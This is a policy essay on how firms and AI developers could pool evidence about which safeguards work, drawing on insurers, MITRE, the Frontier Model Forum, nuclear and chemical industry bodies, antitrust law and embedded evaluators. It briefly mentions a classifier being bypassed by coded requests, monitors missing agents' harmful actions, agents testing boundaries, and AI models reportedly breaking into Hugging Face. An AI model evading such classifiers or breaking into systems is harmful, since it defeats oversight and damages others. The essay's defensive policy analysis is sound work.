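Insurers already hold information about both safeguards and failures. When a firm applies for cyber insurance, it usually describes its safeguards in a questionnaire, and if an attack later succeeds, it may file a claim. An insurer with thousands of customers can compare claims from firms with and without a particular safeguard, then publish the result without naming any firm.

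In 2023 Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, used clients' questionnaires and claims to estimate the effects of security measures. Hardening, which means changing a system's settings to give attackers fewer ways in, had the largest effect. Firms that did this were more than five times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Firms that used multifactor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer one, and Marsh suggested that it works well only when a firm applies it to every sensitive account. The same year Coalition, an American cyber insurer, reported that customers with even one unrepaired critical vulnerability were 33 percent more likely to file a claim.

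These figures are useful, but they probably overstate what a firm would gain by adopting one more safeguard. A firm that hardens its systems is likely to be careful in other ways too, and in a simple comparison the benefits of that care are counted as benefits of hardening. Applicants may also exaggerate their safeguards, since good answers can lower their premiums. And claims data leave out losses that are below the deductible or that the policy excludes.

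The publishers also have commercial interests. Marsh sells insurance and security advice, and Coalition scans its customers' systems for the kind of weakness it warns about in its figures. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, and insurers lose money if they misjudge which safeguards prevent claims. But insurers keep their most useful findings for setting prices, and have more reason to publish those that help sales. Regulators could ask insurers for the claims data behind their estimates, including data on safeguards that seemed to make no difference.

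Insurers also lack good data on total economic losses, as opposed to insured ones, according to Reynolds and colleagues. Lawyers often keep breach reports from insurers as well. An insurer may therefore know that a customer had a safeguard and that an attack succeeded, but not whether the safeguard failed or the attacker went around it.

### Whether firms know what works

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies that measured the effect of security controls. It found that no authority collects this evidence or ranks the controls, and that the existing evidence is scattered across academic studies and industry papers. The two controls that consistently worked best were reducing the number of systems that attackers can reach from the internet, which was the most effective, and installing software updates quickly.

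Woods and Seymour disclose that they both had an affiliation with Coalition, and these are the measures that an insurer can most easily observe by scanning from outside. Uneven measurement is another, more innocent reason for caution. A scan can measure exposed systems fairly accurately, but a questionnaire measures staff training badly, and poor measurement usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. Training could therefore rank low partly because nobody has measured it well. In the 25-firm SCRAM study, failures involving employees' skills and training accounted for most of the losses.

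The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues for measuring security more by the harm incidents cause, such as lost money or interrupted services, than by internal figures such as the number of vulnerabilities a firm has found. Most firms probably know which safeguards they run but know much less about which ones reduce harm. Computer security still has no agreed ranking of safeguards, despite decades of incidents, an insurance market and many researchers. Firms that began using AI agents a year or two ago are unlikely to know more about which of their safeguards work.

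A single firm may also be unable to tell on its own whether a control works. In the 25-firm study, the average firm would wait almost 16 years for one significant incident, which is too long to judge a control by its own losses. Pooling data can therefore produce knowledge that no member had, as well as release what members have kept to themselves. Larkfield is better placed to judge its own controls because it receives false invoices often enough to measure a change.

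### Pooling schemes for AI

In October 2024 MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, launched AI Incident Sharing with partners including Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon Business. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. According to IT Brew (2024), the submitter's organization can in exchange join a community that receives protected, anonymized data about other incidents. This gives firms a reason to contribute, although a member could presumably submit one minor incident and then use the data without contributing again.

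According to MITRE (2024), useful information about an incident includes the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Asking about detection could reveal some safeguards that worked. The data format is based on STIX, which has room for remedies, but the public threat feeds that use STIX contain very few, so providing space for them is not enough.

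MITRE (2025) planned to share incidents faster and offer mitigations alongside them. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it covers mitigations as well as attackers' methods. Larkfield can use the catalogue to find which safeguards people recommend against a hidden instruction in an invoice. MITRE could show which ones work only if it had results from firms that had tried them. MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents firms have submitted or how many of the reports described a successful safeguard.

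Some insurers now cover AI agents specifically. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, announced in July 2025, combines insurance with a standard for agents' safeguards and audits against that standard. Such a company could eventually match audited safeguards to claims, which would be better evidence than applicants' own answers. It will need many customers first, since 200 policyholders, each with a 2 percent chance of a claim per year, would file only about four claims annually. No AI insurer seems to have published such a comparison yet.

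Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked an open hub of trusted security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective priority in AI security, and better sharing of information and incidents sixth. A hub would be more useful if it interviewed firms, as BSIMM does, and also collected results. For each safeguard, an assessor could record how many harmful actions it had stopped in the past year, how many had got through, and how the firm knew. Most firms would leave some answers blank at first, but the blanks would show how many firms had never measured these results.

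### Five developers and thousands of firms

Anonymity depends on how many firms a description could fit. Suppose one of the 10,000 firms in a pooled scheme submits the approval rule and describes itself as a wholesaler with 24 branches that uses an agent to pay invoices. If one member in 20 is a wholesaler, 500 firms could have written the report. If one in ten of those uses an agent to pay invoices, 50 remain. If one in 25 of those has 24 branches, only two remain. An intermediary could delete the number of branches, which would leave 50 candidates without making the report less useful.

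Outsiders can narrow down which company filed an anonymous report only by using details they can check. Larkfield may be the only firm that calls the number in last year's contract. A former clerk would recognize Larkfield from that practice at once, but a reader who doesn't know which firms do it would not. So an intermediary can often keep the method, which other firms need, and remove the facts about the company.

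Anonymous reporting fails for the most advanced AI developers. If there are five of them, a reader guessing at random has a one in five chance of naming the right one. The safeguard described is also likely to identify the developer, because researchers, customers and former employees know a good deal about how each company works. If an anonymous report described classifiers like the ones Anthropic has published, anyone who follows the field would recognize them.

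Pooling the developers' figures doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the five publish only the average share of attacks their safeguards stop, and it is 80 percent. A developer at 95 percent can work out that the other four average about 76. If one of those four has published its own result, the developer can estimate the remaining three more closely.

Random errors protect small groups only by ruining the answer. In a technique called randomized response, each firm secretly tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Did your monitor miss a serious incident this year?" If the coin lands heads, the firm answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the firm tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. Nobody can be sure what a particular yes means, but since a quarter of all firms will say yes by chance alone, an analyst can estimate the true share:

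true share ≈ 2 × (share answering yes − 0.25).

With *n* firms, the typical error in this estimate is about 0.87 ÷ √*n*. That is less than 2 percentage points for 2,500 deploying firms, but 39 points for five developers, or about two of the five. Magrefty proposes a variant for small groups and a method that merges similar answers into clusters, but any method has to give up some accuracy or some privacy.

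Deploying firms can therefore stay anonymous among the many firms like them, and they are also the firms the public knows least about. A reporting scheme for them could start with one industry and a few common uses of agents, if enough firms joined. Developers could use the same scheme to report safeguards they use as ordinary companies, such as approval steps for their own invoices. They would do better to assume that their peers will recognize them when they report safeguards on their most capable models, and to agree in advance on what recipients may do with that information.

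## Industry bodies and outside assessors

When there are too few developers for them to stay anonymous, they can still agree in advance on who may see their safeguards and how recipients may use them. One purpose of an industry body is to set such rules. American nuclear power companies have run one since 1979, and it spreads good practice among all its members. The chemical industry's body held thousands of meetings a year, yet its members cut their pollution no faster than other firms. The bodies AI companies have set up so far are closer to the chemical one, because nobody visits the members to check what they do. Outside assessors now work inside some developers, but the developers can remove details from what the assessors publish.

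### How nuclear plants review one another

In December 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania that year, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for oil companies, described how it worked in about 2010. INPO reviewed each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each review took five or six weeks, including two weeks at the site by a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that review alone.

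An engineer who spends two weeks at someone else's plant can notice a good habit that the staff have never written down, like the Larkfield clerks' use of last year's contract, and introduce it back at the engineer's own plant. A reporting scheme would probably miss it, because somebody would first have to recognize it as worth reporting.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) posts lessons from its reviews on a private website without naming the plant. Once a year, its president meets privately with the power companies' chief executives and reveals every plant's grade, from 1, the best, to 5. In about 2010, some 40 percent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1, which one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award. A company with excellent safeguards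 could therefore earn recognition from the people best able to judge them without telling the public anything.

The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance, because the industry's own insurer may look at them and charges less for sites that do well. The commission expected the insurer to quickly consider withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up INPO, which tells it about serious problems at particular plants. In the 1980s INPO's inspectors found such problems at the Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO looks for performance above the legal minimum in its evaluations, according to GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With INPO*,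 so it doesn't merely repeat the NRC's work.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. But government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and every power company joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

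### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. The programme set out more than 100 management practices and ran workshops where companies could compare methods. Many chemical firms stayed outside the programme, so researchers can compare them with the firms that took part.

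Each company assessed its own progress. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then, for each type of product and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

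relative emissions = actual emissions − (*a* + *b* × size + *c* × size²).

Suppose a plant emits 130 units in a year when similar plants emit 100. The next year it emits 125 and similar plants emit 90. The plant has reduced its pollution, but its excess has grown from 30 to 35, so by this measure it has fallen behind.

Members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half during the study period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members improved at no more than their earlier rate. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, so its result is a reason for caution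 about whether the programme did harm, but it gives no sign that the programme helped.

A firm that expects trouble reducing its pollution may be especially keen to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* If local pressure in New Jersey pushes a company to join, for example, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. They used differences of this kind to compare 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, and again found no benefit from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. That increase is larger than the 6 percent reduction the average plant made each year.

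Neither study measured how much information the companies shared with one another. The companies may have shared good advice but not followed it, or used it to prevent accidents, which emissions data would not show. Still, the results are a reason not to judge an AI industry body by its meetings and documents.

### Inspection, penalties and rivalry

Both bodies spread information about good practice, so something else must explain the difference. INPO inspected plants to see whether they had adopted a practice, while the chemical association accepted each company's own account. A bad review from INPO could also raise a company's insurance costs or bring in the regulator, and King and Lenox suggest that such penalties may explain its success. They add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation reduced competition between them. A power company therefore lost little when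 a plant in another state copied its methods.

Two cases aren't enough to show how much each of these differences mattered, but the chemical industry later added outside verification and a system for disciplining members to Responsible Care. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which Andrew King looks back on the research, reports signs of improvement afterwards, including more members with management systems that reduced toxic waste. Chemical companies were still rivals after the change, so rivalry alone had probably not caused the earlier failure.

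INPO has had trouble attracting companies that don't share its history. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every US power company with a nuclear plant is still a member, but startups designing new reactors are hesitating to join. Only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit because the regulator had not settled its rules for small reactors. AI has many more new companies than nuclear power, and most have no insurer or regulator pressing them to join an industry body.

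### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the main industry body for AI developers. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about risks, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak. "Threats" are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including information about who is behind them. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

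A safeguard that works doesn't fit any of the three categories: flaws, attacks and dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer discovers that requests written in code get past its classifier, and fixes this by translating every request into plain language first. It can report the coded requests as a vulnerability, but the fix has no category. The Frontier Model Forum lists "safeguards" among nine purposes for which members may use what they receive, so a second developer is allowed to use the report to build its own fix, though it might have to work out the translation step for itself.

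The members seem to have shared some safeguards anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions "enhanced safety protocols" alongside collections of jailbreaks. It also describes documents on emerging practices for handling a model's answers to requests that could serve good or harmful purposes in biology and computer security. If these documents explain what each developer does and how well it works, the Forum can be more useful to its members than its three categories suggest.

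Outsiders can't check how much the members of the Frontier Model Forum tell each other about safeguards that work. The Forum said in May 2026 that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no example and no figures. Its page *FMF Information Sharing* lists only three updates since the information-sharing agreement began, the latest from May. The Forum could publish how many items members have shared in each category, how many members have contributed, and how many safeguards they have changed as a result. With only six members in the exchange, a breakdown by company would be sensitive, but totals would reveal very little to an attacker or a rival.

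Such totals would also show whether members free ride. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's public accounts don't mention a minimum contribution, or visits or grades that would reveal a member that receives information without sharing any. The members are also close rivals, unlike the power companies. But a disaster at one developer could bring public anger and new laws on all of them, and a similar shared danger brought the power companies together.

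The Frontier Model Forum warns against sharing schemes that expose contributors to legal reporting duties, because companies would then limit what they share. The worry is reasonable and would be familiar to breach lawyers. But INPO's inspectors have told the regulator about serious problems for decades, and power companies still let them into their plants. Members can still be candid with a body that reports to a regulator if it reports only the worst cases and they know the threshold beforehand.

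### Which bodies would admit Larkfield

Larkfield could not join the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. The Forum said in its February update that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. Several newer projects have a wider reach, at least as described.

The US government's 2025 AI strategy called for an AI security ISAC (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, from February 2026, Nick Andersen described the plan as a memo still awaiting a decision and gave no launch date. CISA wanted to avoid duplicating exchanges that private companies already ran. The center would handle threats, vulnerabilities and incident reports, so organizations could again lack a dedicated place to share safeguards that work.

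In July the White House set up a separate group that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy companies. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that members share weaknesses that AI systems have found in their software. The group includes some firms that deploy AI, but it deals with flaws in ordinary software, not with how to control an AI agent.

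The Open Secure AI Alliance comes closest to what Larkfield needs. It formed in late July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On August 4 it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), organizations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would analyze the reports, warn anyone affected, identify safeguards that kept failing, and recommend improvements based on that evidence. By the time of the proposal, its members included Visa, Capital One and BlackRock, which mainly use AI to run other businesses, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

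Under the draft principles listed in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), reviews would cover human operations as well as models and software, so SAFE could in theory record a phone call to a supplier. It could also publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to reuse. Jacob Krell, a security executive, expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes accounts of agents that tested a boundary and failed to cross it. SAFE could use these reports to share effective safeguards if it asked what stopped the agent.

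SAFE was still a draft open for comment in August, and it does not change existing legal duties. Capital One once had to hand over its breach report, so its lawyers may hesitate to let its engineers write candidly to 120 other organizations.

The alliance's members have already shared some safeguards as working software. At a security conference in August, Microsoft contributed a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Uber contributed a tool for detecting trouble with AI agents. Passengers choose Uber for its rides, so the company loses little by publishing the tool. This fits the prediction that firms most readily share safeguards that have modest commercial value to them.

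The largest developers may create a standards body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing one. A good standard can spread a safeguard to thousands of firms that had no part in writing it. But the oil industry's experience shows a risk. The American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling heard that it had increasingly settled for the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. The commission concluded that a safety body for oil should be separate from the industry's lobbyists. An AI standards body would face the same risk if companies with weak safeguards had to approve every standard.

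| Body | Stage | Could a deploying firm join? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Sharing since 2025 | Not unless it is also a leading developer | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities |
| AI-ISAC | Planned as of February 2026 | Undecided | Threats, vulnerabilities, incidents |
| White House group | Announced July 2026 | Yes, if it provides an essential service | Software flaws found by AI |
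| SAFE | Draft as of August 2026 | Yes | Incidents and near misses |
| Standards body | In talks as of September 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |

None of the five has working safeguards as its main subject, though a standards body could choose it.

### When cooperation looks like collusion

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, for instance by fixing prices or limiting what they sell. Explaining a safeguard to a rival is not normally such an agreement. If Larkfield tells five other wholesalers about its approval rule, its suppliers have nothing to complain about. But if all six then agree to make every new supplier wait a week for payment, the suppliers could argue that the wholesalers have fixed payment terms.

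The measures that made INPO effective would carry more legal risk for AI developers than its workshops would. If developers agreed not to release a model until it passed a common test, and to expel any member that broke the agreement, a court could see this as rivals jointly holding back their products. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far an industry can punish its own members. According to the Tuck School of Business, effective programmes get around this limit by relying on outside organizations or on the threat of government regulation.

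AI companies now have a concrete reason to worry about antitrust claims. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

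The suit is about the pace of development, and an exchange of test results would be much easier to defend. But a cautious lawyer may still prefer to keep a company's engineers away from a competitor's while the case is open, whatever they plan to discuss. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, which may reassure members that already take part, but a company that has not joined an exchange has to pay for legal advice first.

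For *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could state, for example, that developers may compare how they build and test classifiers but should not discuss prices or release dates. Such guidance would cost little and could come quickly, but it would not stop private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers from suing, because they don't need a regulator's permission.

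A narrow antitrust exemption would give more protection than guidance, and Congress has passed such exemptions before, for sharing information about the year 2000 bug and about cyber threats. Neither seems to have led to widespread price-fixing, though nobody has studied this closely. Guidance is probably enough for developers that only want to explain their safeguards to one another. If they want to enforce common rules as INPO does, they will probably need an exemption or a regulator that imposes the penalties.

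### Assessors inside the developers

An outside assessor can find safeguards that a company would never describe in a public document. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

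OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Much depends on how the companies use these powers, and the first test was discouraging. On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. The ban on vetoes did allow METR to publish a conclusion unwelcome to Anthropic, that the company's August risk report had understated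 the acceleration.

That assessment concerned the speed of research, and the argument for redacting it is weaker for safeguards that don't make a model more capable, such as a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Assessors could help readers judge redactions by stating what kind of evidence each one removes and what reason the company gave. California already requires something similar when developers redact their published safety frameworks.

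METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may see them solve the same problem in different ways. Suppose one company's monitor misses 2 percent of an agent's harmful actions and the other's misses 10 percent. METR could hardly tell the second company about the first one's method without breaking a confidence. Even asking whether the company had tried checking an agent's actions in batches might give the method away. INPO solved this problem by getting every member to agree that it could pass on lessons without naming the site. With only two developers, each would know the lesson came from the other, so they would have to agree to share the method openly.

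The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish and advise. An assessor's findings would have more influence if an insurer used them to set prices or a regulator received them in full.

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what standards to apply. If they report only whether each company meets the minimum, other firms will learn little from them.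 INPO's reviewers, by contrast, look for practices that go beyond the minimum and pass them on.

The audits will cover six very large companies, and a wholesaler can't afford anything similar. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each reactor. But the most useful part of its method is a visit from someone who does the same job elsewhere, which costs little. Suppose 30 wholesalers in a trade association each lent a clerk for two days a year to visit another member, and the association wrote up what the clerks saw without naming the hosts. At $300 a day, the clerks' time would cost $18,000 a year, less than half of what Larkfield lost to a single false invoice.
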